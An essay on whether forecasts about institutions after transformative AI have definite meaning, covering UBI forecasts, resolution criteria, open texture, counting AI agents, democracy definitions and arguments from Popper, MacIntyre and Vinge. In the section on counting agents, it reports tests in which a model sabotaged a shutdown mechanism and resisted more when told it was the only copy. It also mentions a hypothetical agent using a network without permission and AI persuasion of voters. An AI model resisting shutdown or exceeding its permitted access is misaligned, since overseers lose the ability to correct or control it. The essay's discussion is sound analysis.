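# Forecasting institutions after transformative AI: whether the questions are meaningful and what the answers can support

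## What a forecast of institutions after advanced AI claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Because AGI is defined by what it can do and transformative AI by its effects, one could in principle arrive without the other. Not all writers use the terms this way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight targets that forecasters aim at, from matching the range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities to automating AI research itself.

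An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, with some means of enforcement, that organises what people do. Property, the firm, the parliament and legal personhood are all institutions. People already predict what will become of them once AI can do nearly all human work. An economic prediction might be that governments will pay every adult a cash income because few people will be able to earn a wage. A political one might be that elected parliaments will still set taxes and budgets twenty years after AGI. A moral one might be that courts will recognise some digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, as persons with rights. The prediction about cash income is fairly easy to check, since one can look up whether governments make the payments. It is harder to say whether a parliament still decides anything if its members always follow an AI system's advice,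 and there is no agreed test for subjective experience in a computer.

### Four kinds of claim about one institution

The cash income in the economic example is a universal basic income (UBI). *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) calls UBI the best known of several proposals for sharing the gains from AGI. It is a good test case because people have made at least four kinds of claim about it, and each kind needs different support.

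An unconditional forecast gives the overall probability of an outcome. Metaculus is a website that combines such forecasts from volunteers. *When will a 1M-population country adopt Universal Basic Income?* (casens, 2021) collected estimates there until March 2025, and the combined estimate was December 2036. A related question listed beside it showed a 5% chance that the US, the UK, China or any EU country would enact a UBI before 2030. These forecasts mix together futures where AGI arrives soon, futures where it never arrives, and futures where some country adopts a UBI for reasons unrelated to AI.

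A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome on the supposition that some other event has happened. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?*, 181 forecasters put the chance at 25% in July 2026. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away can still answer that question, and the answer carries no information about when AGI will come. To get an unconditional probability, one has to multiply by the probability of the supposed event. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance, and a UBI five years after it a 25% chance, should give the two together a 15% chance. The supposition can also cover more than it seems to. In Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), forecasters suppose, unless a question specifies otherwise, that AGI has not caused human extinction, so they can give a good outcome a high probability while thinking extinction quite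 likely.

Economists also deduce claims about UBI from models. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, worked out how good AI must get before its profits could pay for a UBI with no new taxes and no new jobs. The model economy consists of many tasks, and machines do a fixed 42% of them. As AI makes the machines more productive, a growing share of national income, R, goes to the owners of capital. The state collects a fraction Θ of that income, and running costs use up a fraction c of what it collects. A UBI that costs a share b of national income is then affordable when

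Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ b.

Nayebi sets b at 11%, enough for $12,000 a year per American adult, and Θ at 14.5%, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate. With these values, AI must reach five to six times the productivity of earlier automation. That happens around 2028 if AI capability doubles every year from 2025, or around 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

The claim is that the state could fund a UBI if the assumptions held, not that a UBI will exist, and a reader can test that claim today. Suppose running costs take half, which is the more efficient of the two cases Nayebi plots. The state then keeps 7.25% of the income that goes to capital. The UBI costs 11% of national income, so the state could not fund it even if all national income went to capital. The formula still produces a threshold because it lets R, capital's share of national income, exceed 100%. At the stated threshold, R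 would have to be about 150%. With a public share of one third, which Nayebi also considers, R would need to be about 67%, which is at least possible. A larger public share therefore does make a UBI affordable sooner, but the headline number and its dates do not hold up.

A scenario is a course of events presented as possible, with or without a probability. One of the best known is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its two endings, most people in 2029 either go through the motions of their jobs or collect "an incredibly luxurious universal basic income", a passage reprinted in Bmann Consulting's *AI 2027* notes. The next chapter is titled "Takeover". The group says it aims for predictive accuracy but grants that *AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures. Its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, is labeled "a recommendation, not a prediction". Neither scenario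 gives a separate probability for a detail such as the basic income, so a reader who concludes that a lavish basic income is likely is relying on their own estimate.

### Content, grounds and checking

People who ask whether anyone can predict life after AGI are usually asking three questions at once: whether the forecast has definite content, whether anyone could have grounds for it, and whether anyone could check it in time for the answer to matter. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another.

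A question is well-defined when its terms determine the right answer for each relevant way the world could turn out. Forecasting sites try to achieve this with resolution criteria, the written rules for judging the question later. These rules are harder to write than they look. On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, a small market called *Which UBI policy will be adopted after mass unemployment due to AI?* divides possible payments into three levels. The lowest equals the 2023 minimum wage, the middle equals the median income, and the "utopian" level equals or exceeds "the top 90% annual income". Read literally, the top 90% includes everyone except the poorest tenth, so the threshold for the utopian level would be below the median. The market's author surely meant the 90th percentile, but a judge in 2040 would have to choose between the wording and the intention. The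 bettors don't seem to have read the rules closely either, because the probabilities of the four options (the three levels and no UBI) add up to 165%, although only one can win.

Even a carefully worded question can leave out what people care about. A government could give every citizen shares in AI firms instead of cash, a policy that Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital. Citizens might be better off than under a universal basic income (UBI), but a judge would still have to answer "no" to a question about whether the government had adopted a UBI.

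Forecasts of US employment after AGI have definite content but weak grounds. In July 2026, Metaculus showed an estimate of 39.7% for the US employment-to-population ratio five years after AGI, with a spread from 17.7% to 55.6%. The ratio was close to 60% in 2025. Government statisticians publish it every month, so once people agree on when AGI arrived, there will be little to argue about. But no economy has gone through the arrival of AGI, so forecasters have only models and historical analogies to go on, and the width of their spread fairly reflects that.

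A forecast can also have grounds but be too vague to test. At a July 2025 workshop on civilisation after AGI, convened by David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to cut protections for their own citizens. The claim has grounds in historical episodes, but as a forecast it doesn't specify which states will do this, how far they will go or by when, and hardly anything that happened could show it to be false. The next speaker, Liam Patell, argued that citizens' welfare can hold up under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, and both speakers could easily be right. In the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud says it is "not a total mystery" what the main forces will be, but wishes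 the organisers had prompted speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

A forecast can have clear content and still be hard to check. The UBI question from casens is reasonably definite, and the history of pilots and legislation gives forecasters some grounds for an answer, but it isn't scheduled to resolve until 2 January 2100. Questions about the world five years after AGI are worse, because nobody can score them if AGI never comes. If it does come, governments will have made many of the decisions that the forecasts could have informed before anyone can score them. The question about a UBI before 2030 is much easier to check, but it tells us little about institutions after AGI unless AGI arrives well before then.

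Forecasts need to be checked across many questions because a single outcome shows very little about whether a probability was good. Checking many forecasts shows the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 25% likely happen about a quarter of the time. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better.

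Suppose one forecaster gives a universal basic income (UBI) a 25% chance and another gives it 10%, and each is scored by squared error, where lower is better. If no UBI appears, the second forecaster does better, with 0.01 against 0.0625. If one does appear, the first does better, with 0.5625 against 0.81. Over many such questions where 25% is the correct probability, the first forecaster's average advantage is 0.0225 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The forecasters would need roughly 130 independent questions for the expected lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. The Metaculus series has 33 questions, and they are far from independent because they all concern the aftermath of the same event.

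Anyone who forecasts the world after AGI has to rely for credibility on a track record with shorter-term, more ordinary questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that such a record does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. They cite a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalists and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

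### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast about "AGI" may not be about society at all. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** an AI system with the capability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** companies have built the capability into widely used products or workflows, but broad effects on society have yet to appear.
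- **Societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable effects, at a significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

Nobody knows how long the gaps between these stages will be. Sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first adopted it. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Institutions could well lag further behind, because a parliament has to notice a change, debate it and pass a law, and societal transformation in the RAND sense is only the start of the changes it would be responding to.

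Sarma and colleagues find that most forecasting methods are aimed primarily at capability. Their review is a broad synthesis, not a systematic one, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers checked. Still, the methods it covers, including surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets on the date of AGI, projections of computing power and extrapolated trends, mostly concern what AI systems will be able to do. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the date in a survey from the year before. That result is some evidence about capability, but hardly any about whether property or parliaments will work the same way in 2060.

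The same survey shows how uncertain the delay between AI capability and social change is. When the question was about full automation of labour, the median forecast was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap in one place to the difference between having a capability and deploying it, and in another to how the question was framed. If framing explains most of the gap, the 69 years are very weak evidence of how long society will take to change.

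### Who works on the societal stage

Few people study institutions after advanced AI, though the number has grown since 2025. Duvenaud's first workshop had thirteen talks, ten of which run for eight minutes or less in the recordings. A second workshop followed in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, states the assumptions that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. The meeting's conclusions therefore depend on both assumptions, and many researchers doubt the second. The organisers scheduled a third meeting for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists its themes as political economy, the roles AIs might take on in society, and cultural and moral change.

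Other groups have taken up related questions. The *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop*, held at a machine learning conference in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, was about which research stays relevant once AGI is widely available. The Foresight Institute planned a workshop in Seoul that year, *After AGI*, to map positive futures. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, compare redistribution schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues for a global dividend funded by concentrated AI wealth.

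*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, written by the organisers after the first meeting, reported that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. It said the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold", which depends on at least one institution, property rights, surviving the arrival of AGI.

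## Whether the questions have definite answers

The question "Will property rights survive AGI?" may not have a definite answer. Suppose that in 2060 the records still list a human owner for every building and every share, but AI systems decide what happens to all of them, and the listed owners can neither follow the decisions nor reverse them. Someone who knew every fact about that world could still be unsure whether property rights had survived. Forecasting is usually hard because we don't know the facts yet, but here the uncertainty comes from what the words in the question mean.

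Philosophers have described several ways a question can lack a definite answer. A word in it can be vague, the question can assume something false, or features that used to occur together can stop doing so.

### Blurry edges

Bertrand Russell's *Vagueness* (1923) discusses the old puzzle of a man who loses his hairs one at a time. He starts with a full head of hair and ends up bald, so it seems that one particular hair must have made the difference. Russell thought this absurd. "Bald" certainly applies to some men and certainly doesn't apply to others, with what he called a penumbra between them, where neither answer is right. The penumbra has no sharp border either, so agreeing not to use the word inside it doesn't solve the problem.

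Other philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that one hair does make the difference, though nobody can find out which. The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster, because a judge can't resolve a question with a fact nobody can find.

The definition of AGI, which refers to "most" economically valuable work, also has borderline cases. A system might be able to do jobs that account for 60% of all wages but only 45% of all working hours. Whether it can do "most" of the work depends on whether work is measured by wages or by hours, which the definition doesn't specify.

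Vagueness is usually easy to fix by setting a cutoff. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The cutoff is arbitrary, but people can use it to classify nearly everyone. Even without a cutoff, vagueness does no harm if the outcome is far from borderline.

### False presuppositions

The question "Will American lorry drivers earn more in 2050 than they do today?" assumes that there will be lorry drivers in 2050. If there are none, it is unclear whether the answer is no or the question has no answer.

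Russell and P. F. Strawson disagreed about a question of this form: whether "The king of France is bald" is true or false when there is no king of France. *Strawson*, Cohen's (2008) lecture notes on Strawson's 1950 paper "On Referring", explains the difference. On Russell's theory, the sentence entails that there is a king, so it is false. On Strawson's theory, the sentence presupposes that there is a king, so it is neither true nor false. *Presuppositions, negation, and existence* quotes Strawson as saying that the question of truth or falsity "simply doesn't arise".

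Russell replied that how to use the word "false" here was "purely a verbal question", a remark that Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson’s Early Work*, argues is true but not very helpful. In forecasting, the choice changes the probability a forecaster should give, even if their beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that no lorry drivers will be left in 2050, and a 50% chance of higher pay if there are some. The forecaster should answer 30% if the judge follows Russell and resolves the question as "no" when there are no drivers, but 50% if the judge follows Strawson and voids it.

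Questions that use "every" or "all" can have the opposite problem. In standard logic, "every lorry driver earns a living wage" is true when there are no lorry drivers. A judge who applied that convention would have to answer yes, even though nobody was earning a living wage by driving a lorry.

Question writers can specify how a question resolves if the drivers disappear, without deciding whether Russell or Strawson was right. It is harder to notice the assumptions a question depends on, especially those that have always been true.

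### Open texture

In "Verifiability" (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked whether we should call an apparent cat that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The way people have used "cat" so far doesn't settle the question. Waismann's German term for this meant the porosity of concepts, and a colleague suggested the English name "open texture" (Ogleznev, 2022, *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*).

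Shapiro and Roberts say more exactly that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. People use "gold" quite definitely, but somebody might discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. A sharper rule can help with "bald", because we already know which cases are unclear, but we can't write one in advance for "gold" because we don't know what unclear cases will turn up.

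Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by the philosopher Simon Blackburn that has an example closer to institutions. For most of history, the woman whose egg became the child also carried it, and usually raised it too. Blackburn thinks that once technology allows three different women to do these things, it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. An assumption has failed here, as it does when lorry drivers disappear, but the word "mother" is left with three candidates rather than nothing to apply to.

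Not everyone accepts that open texture is so common. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that words such as "gold" refer to whatever shares a certain underlying nature, so science can settle the odd cases. That may work for gold, but it doesn't help much with "wage" or "parliament", because people made these things and they have no underlying nature for science to discover. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not adequately separating what words mean from what we can find out. This seems a fair criticism of the cat example, since an animal that will grow enormous tomorrow may already differ from ordinary cats today. It doesn't apply to the mother example, because we can know everything about the three women and still have no answer.

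### The concepts that economists rely on

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit applied a similar worry to economics in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (February 2026). Kulveit objects that economists tend to change the numbers in their models while keeping the basic concepts, along with background conditions such as stable property rights. The term "open texture" fits several of the essay's examples well, though Kulveit doesn't use it.

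An AI system has features of both capital and labour. Capital is something people produce, own and trade, such as a tractor. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and can't learn a new job. Labour is the work people do, and nobody can own people. Manufacturers can build more tractors in a year, but raising more farmers takes decades. A company can buy and copy an AI system like a machine, but the system also makes decisions and learns new tasks like a worker.

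Kulveit points out that this puzzle is older than AI, because one can also ask whether the slaves in a slave economy count as labour or capital. They did human work, but owners bought and sold them as property. The answer would change labour's share of national income. Suppose free workers earn 50% of national income, enslaved people produce another 30%, which their owners keep, and land and equipment bring in the rest. Labour's share is 50% if it includes only what workers receive, and 80% if it includes everything they produce. If human wages after AGI make up 10% of national income and the work of AI agents brings their owners 70%, labour's share is 10% by the first method and, provided AI agents count as workers, 80% by the second.

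The usual definition, the part of national income paid for human work, gives a clear answer of 10%. That is the right number for judging whether people can live on their wages, but it is less useful for judging whether production still depends on agents who might refuse to work. The comparison with slavery is also limited, because enslaved people were persons whatever the law called them, and nobody knows whether any AI system is a person. But the accounting problem is the same whether or not AI systems are persons.

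Standard economic models tacitly assume that the final consumers are people. Firms seek profit, but the profit eventually goes to people, who spend it on things they want. If AI systems come to own capital and have goals of their own, they will do some of this spending for their own ends, and Kulveit thinks economists should probably count it as consumption. An AI system might, for example, spend a billion dollars on computing power to prove theorems that no human asked for. If statisticians included such spending in total consumption but counted only humans in the population, consumption per person could triple without any human becoming better off.

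The boundary of a firm raises both a factual and a conceptual problem. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because giving orders inside an organisation is sometimes cheaper than making deals on a market. A firm's boundary lies where the two cost the same. AI might make both much cheaper, so Kulveit thinks the size of firms could shift in unpredictable directions. One reader of the essay expected market deals to become more expensive instead, because AI makes scams easier. Data could settle that disagreement, but not the question of what counts as a firm if the concept becomes less coherent, as Kulveit suggests it might. If one AI system runs forty registered companies, a registrar will count forty firms, but an economist who wants to know how many independent decision-makers are setting prices may count one.

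Another reader objected that the essay didn't give clear examples of models whose conclusions fail for these reasons. AI systems that consume, for example, don't seem to undermine a prediction of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share. This is a good but limited objection. "The labour share will fall" has a definite meaning as long as "labour" is defined as human work. Open texture causes more trouble when someone then reads a familiar meaning into the number, such as inferring that people are richer because consumption is higher.

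### How many agents there are

Kulveit also observes that models of competition assume one can count the competitors. If someone can copy, split or merge AI systems at will, it isn't clear how to count them.

Lawyers have a practical reason to want a definite way to count AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult AI systems from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist. Are the original agent and its copies one agent or eighteen, and are the other companies' systems part of the same agent?

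The article proposes counting AI agents by their goals, so that several systems form one agent if together they behave as though they were pursuing one coherent set of goals. It bases this on deterrence, using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, the twins are two agents, and punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't change what Betty does. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, they count as one agent. Anna will then gladly take the blame while Betty carries on, so deterring them requires punishing both.

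This rule is hard to apply to actual AI systems. A copy may have all of the original's memories or none. Developers can replace an agent's parts one at a time. Researchers can't yet reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so they have to infer them from behaviour, and two systems can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether AI systems care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies.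 This evidence is weak because changing the wording of a prompt can affect a model's behaviour for many other reasons.

The article's proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. An AI system could act for an A-corp only by presenting the company's digital certificate, so the law could count companies instead of the AI systems inside them. The article predicts that each A-corp would come to behave like a single agent, because its AI managers wouldn't want to share money and computing power with systems that had other goals. The number of A-corps would be definite even if this prediction turned out to be wrong. Nothing like a register of A-corps exists yet. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a corporation must register a subsidiary, while an AI agent can create further agents without registering them.

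Whether copies count as one seller or several also affects economic forecasts. A common measure of market concentration squares each seller's percentage share and adds up the squares. Ten sellers with 10% each score 1,000. If an economist counts all ten as one seller because they are copies with the same goals, the score is 10,000, the same as for a monopoly.

### "Will this country be a democracy?"

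Whether some country will be a democracy in 2060 depends on how democracy is defined. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project at the University of Gothenburg, a widely used source, publishes five indices based on different conceptions of democracy (V-Dem 2026). The most basic one measures electoral democracy. Our World in Data's *The 'Varieties of Democracy' data* explains that in an electoral democracy, citizens elect their political leaders in free and fair elections, all adult citizens have the right to vote, and people have freedom of expression and association. The index measures degrees of democracy, so a yes-or-no question also needs a cut-off, which is another case of the blurry-edge problem.

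This definition settles some strange cases. If a government stops holding elections because an AI system can predict the results almost perfectly, the country is no longer a democracy. If voters freely elect a parliament that always follows an AI system's advice, the country is still a democracy by this definition, although many people would say that its voters no longer govern it.

The definition also gives a definite answer for a country with fifty million human citizens and a billion AI systems that can't vote, though some may find it appalling. *Visualizing the erosion of American democracy*, a newsletter article, describes the voting-rights component as the share of adult citizens who have the legal right to vote. Even if all billion AI systems were digital minds, they wouldn't affect that share unless the law made them citizens.

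Copied voters are a harder case. Suppose the law makes digital minds citizens in a country with ten million human voters. A week before the election, one digital mind makes eleven million copies of itself, and they all vote the same way and win. Nobody has stuffed a ballot box or bribed or threatened anyone. Whether every adult citizen could vote depends on who counts as an adult citizen, and it is unclear whether a week-old copy with forty years of memories is an adult. It is also unclear whether a law that gave all the copies a single vote between them would be treating one citizen fairly or disenfranchising eleven million.

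Existing usage doesn't settle whether the copies count as one agent or many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle from John Locke, about a prince and a cobbler who seem to swap minds. We can say that they switched bodies or that they switched psychologies, and either answer fits past usage. Counting by goals doesn't help either. By that rule the copies are probably one agent, but loyal members of a political party may also share political goals, and nobody thinks they should get one vote between them. A method of counting that works for deterring crime can be wrong for elections. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the general point with tomatoes, which cooks group with lettuce and biologists group with oranges.

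Easily shaped opinions are a less exotic case and probably a more likely one. Kulveit compares people living among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with parents, who can often change what the child wants without force, by pointing out consequences or introducing the child to new things. Suppose the governing party's AI system talks to every voter each evening and persuades 70% of them to support the party. The opposition is free to publish and campaign, and there is no fraud, intimidation, vote-buying or violence. Those are the distortions the newsletter article lists, so by that list the election is fair.

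But people value fair elections partly because they give voters control over the government, and here the voters are largely under the government's control. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary campaigns also persuade people, so there is no sharp line between persuasion and control. The other part is that an honest vote count used to be a reasonable sign that the result reflected the voters' own judgement, and in this case it isn't. V-Dem relies on country experts to rate much of what it measures, so a forecast of the country's score would be partly a forecast of what those experts decide to call free and fair.

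### Concepts that survived earlier changes

One objection is that the same worry would have applied to "corporation" and "citizen", yet both words have survived enormous changes and people still use them without much confusion. A corporation can outlast all of its original owners, managers and employees, and Arbel and colleagues rely on this feature when they extend the idea to AI. The word "citizen" remained in use after slavery ended and women gained the vote. Shapiro and Roberts explain that when an odd case turns up, people can decide whether the word applies, let it take on more than one meaning, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother".

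This reply is correct that once copied voters exist, people will probably find something sensible to say about them. But a forecaster has to know what the question means before then. Swiss women didn't get the vote in federal elections until 1971. Someone in 1900 who predicted that Switzerland would be a democracy in 1950 was right in the sense that most people then gave the word. But Switzerland in 1950 fell far short of V-Dem's standard of voting rights for all adult citizens. People still use the word "democracy", yet whether the prediction came true depends on whose definition one uses.

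### Four repairs and what they cost

A question writer can define an institution by its function. A democracy might be any arrangement that lets the governed remove their rulers peacefully, with or without ballots and parliaments. This definition can cover new forms of government, and it excludes governments that merely keep up the old ceremonies. But institutions have several functions, and people disagree about which one matters. An AI ruler that gave people exactly what they wanted, but that nobody could dismiss, would serve the public's interests and still fail the removal test. Choosing one function settles that disagreement only by stipulation. The definition is also harder to check, because no official record shows whether people could have removed a government they never tried to remove.

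A question writer can keep the familiar concept and list in advance how it applies to particular cases, for example that copies share one vote and AI systems don't count as citizens. Most resolution criteria work this way, and the list is worth making, but it can't be complete. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example was a rule against vehicles in the park. Ogleznev notes that listing cars, buses and trucks still doesn't settle whether the rule covers electric wheelchairs or hoverboards. Waismann thought that refining a definition would never reach a final stage.

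A list doesn't have to be complete to be useful, as long as the cases it misses are unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to futures where the answer is clearly yes, 30% to futures where it is clearly no, and 10% to futures where the rules give no answer. The probability of a "yes" ruling is then between 60% and 70%, depending on how the judge handles the unclear cases, which is a tolerable range. If the unclear futures had 50%, the forecast would reflect the judge's choices more than the country's future. Longer lists make unclear cases less likely, but they are harder to read and replace the question people cared about with the drafter's rulings.

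A proxy question is about something measurable instead, such as whether V-Dem's electoral democracy score will be above 0.5 in 2060. Russell observed a century ago that a precise belief is less likely to be true than a vague one, but often more useful if it is true. A proxy is more precise, but it isn't guaranteed to track the thing that matters. People choose proxies that have tracked it in the past, and AGI might change that. The employment rate is a good indicator of poverty while most people need wages, but a much worse one if they can live well without a job. V-Dem's score could likewise stay high while an AI system shaped every voter's opinions. The question also depends on V-Dem still existing in 2060 with the same definitions.

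The remaining option is to avoid institutional words and ask about physical and behavioural facts. For example, how much electricity will go to data centres that no human can switch off? If 60% of a country's human adults tell pollsters they want the head of government gone, will that person leave office within two years? Such questions keep their meaning through many changes in law and vocabulary. They are still slightly vague, as Russell found even the metre and the second to be, but that amount of vagueness rarely matters.

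The drawback of replacing words like "property" and "democracy" with specific facts is that a forecaster has to work out again which facts are worth asking about. Each word groups many facts together because people care about the combination. It would take dozens of questions to cover what people mean by "democracy", and the answers still wouldn't determine whether the copied voters had been one citizen or eleven million. A forecaster can predict how many copies there will be, how many votes they will cast and whether the humans can outvote them, but whether that arrangement deserves to be called democracy depends partly on what people ought to value.

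## Arguments that future institutions cannot be foreseen

Some writers have argued that nobody could foresee certain parts of the future, however good their data and methods became. This is a stronger claim than saying that nobody today could work out the answer to a question about 2060. Such a question can still have a definite answer, and being unable to work it out doesn't alone rule out forecasting it, since people often forecast uncertain things.

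### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper was attacking historicism, the view that history follows laws from which social scientists can predict its next stages. The main example was Marxism. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, reprints the argument, which goes roughly like this:

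1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Hardly anyone denies that knowledge influences history, but it is harder to show that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow. Popper argued briefly that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper granted that this was not a proof, and later published a longer argument that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results.

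*Popper and the Course of History*, an essay in the free-market Mises Institute's Mises Wire, objects that Popper's short reason is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. A student might still know every answer. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference, because the essay also accepts that people will probably keep making discoveries nobody anticipated.

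A more important gap in Popper's argument is that people can predict a discovery without knowing what it will consist of. In the early twentieth century, people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Forecasts of AGI similarly describe what the system will be able to do, not how it will work, so Popper's argument doesn't rule them out.

Popper wrote that the argument covers historical developments only as far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. It therefore applies to a particular institution only to the extent that the institution depends on discoveries that nobody has made. Even inheritance, which people have practised for thousands of years, may depend on such discoveries. *Dos Capital*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that inheritance depends on owners dying, and predicts that sufficiently advanced AI would solve ageing.

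Popper's argument will probably have more force after AGI than it had in 1957. If AI systems make discoveries five times as fast as people did, a twenty-year forecast will be about as exposed to unforeseen discoveries as a hundred-year forecast used to be.

Popper did allow conditional predictions in social science. He called unconditional forecasts prophecies and thought they were possible only in special cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because they combine tested laws with the current positions of the sun, moon and earth, and because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Popper thought modern society was neither isolated nor repetitive. A trend can't take the place of a law, because it may reverse when the conditions behind it change. Elected governments became far more common over the twentieth century,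 but that alone is little reason to expect more of them once governments no longer need human workers or soldiers.

Popper had in mind conditional predictions from theories that people can test, and a forecast does not become one just because it begins "five years after AGI". "If a machine does a job as well as a person at a tenth of the cost, and employers are free to choose, pay for that job will fall" is roughly of this kind, because economists can look for cases where the conditions hold. "If AGI arrives, there will be a universal basic income five years later" is also conditional, but nobody has tested a law that connects the two. The condition also leaves out everything else that people will discover and decide in those five years.

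Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. Hudelson may be right, but a forecaster would still have to find such a law before relying on it.

### Concepts nobody has yet

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *After Virtue* (1981), while attacking the claim that managers have expert knowledge of how to control social outcomes. MacIntyre had lectured on the subject in 1972, and the blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021) announces the recording as a "delicious discovery". This version is about concepts, where Popper's was about scientific results:

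1. To predict a radically new invention, someone has to explain what it is.
2. To explain what it is, they need the concept of it.
3. Working out that concept is the essential step in inventing it.
4. So anyone able to predict the invention has already made it.

MacIntyre imagines a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. The listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster invents the wheel by describing its hub, spokes and rim, so nobody can invent it later.

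MacIntyre's argument matters for institutions because they consist partly of concepts. Nobody can found a limited company until someone has thought of limited liability. But people often describe an institution long before anyone adopts it, and in the meantime forecasters can predict its adoption. In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed a cash grant for every young adult, so forecasters have had more than two centuries to think about universal payments. The argument therefore applies only to institutions that nobody has thought of, which excludes a universal basic income, a world government and companies run by AI.

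Even then, forecasters may be able to predict something general. Without any concept of a wheel, the Stone Age forecaster could still have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads. A forecaster today could likewise predict that people will find some way to make the owners of AI agents pay for the damage their agents do, even without knowing what the arrangement will be.

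It is hard to say what fraction of the important institutions of 2060 will be ones that nobody has described yet. Parliaments, central banks, public pensions and limited companies all existed in 1960 and still exist, which suggests that the fraction needn't be large over a century of ordinary change. A century with AGI may be different. MacIntyre thought some of social life was predictable, such as people keeping to timetables and catching more colds in winter.

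### Minds greater than human

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, came across the problem while trying to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's account of the editor's reply: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the difficulty into a general argument:

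1. Technology will soon create minds greater than human.
2. Those minds will then drive progress, much faster than people could.
3. People cannot work out what minds greater than their own will do.
4. So people cannot foresee the world after such minds arrive.

Vinge called the event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge did forecast the event's timing, writing that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

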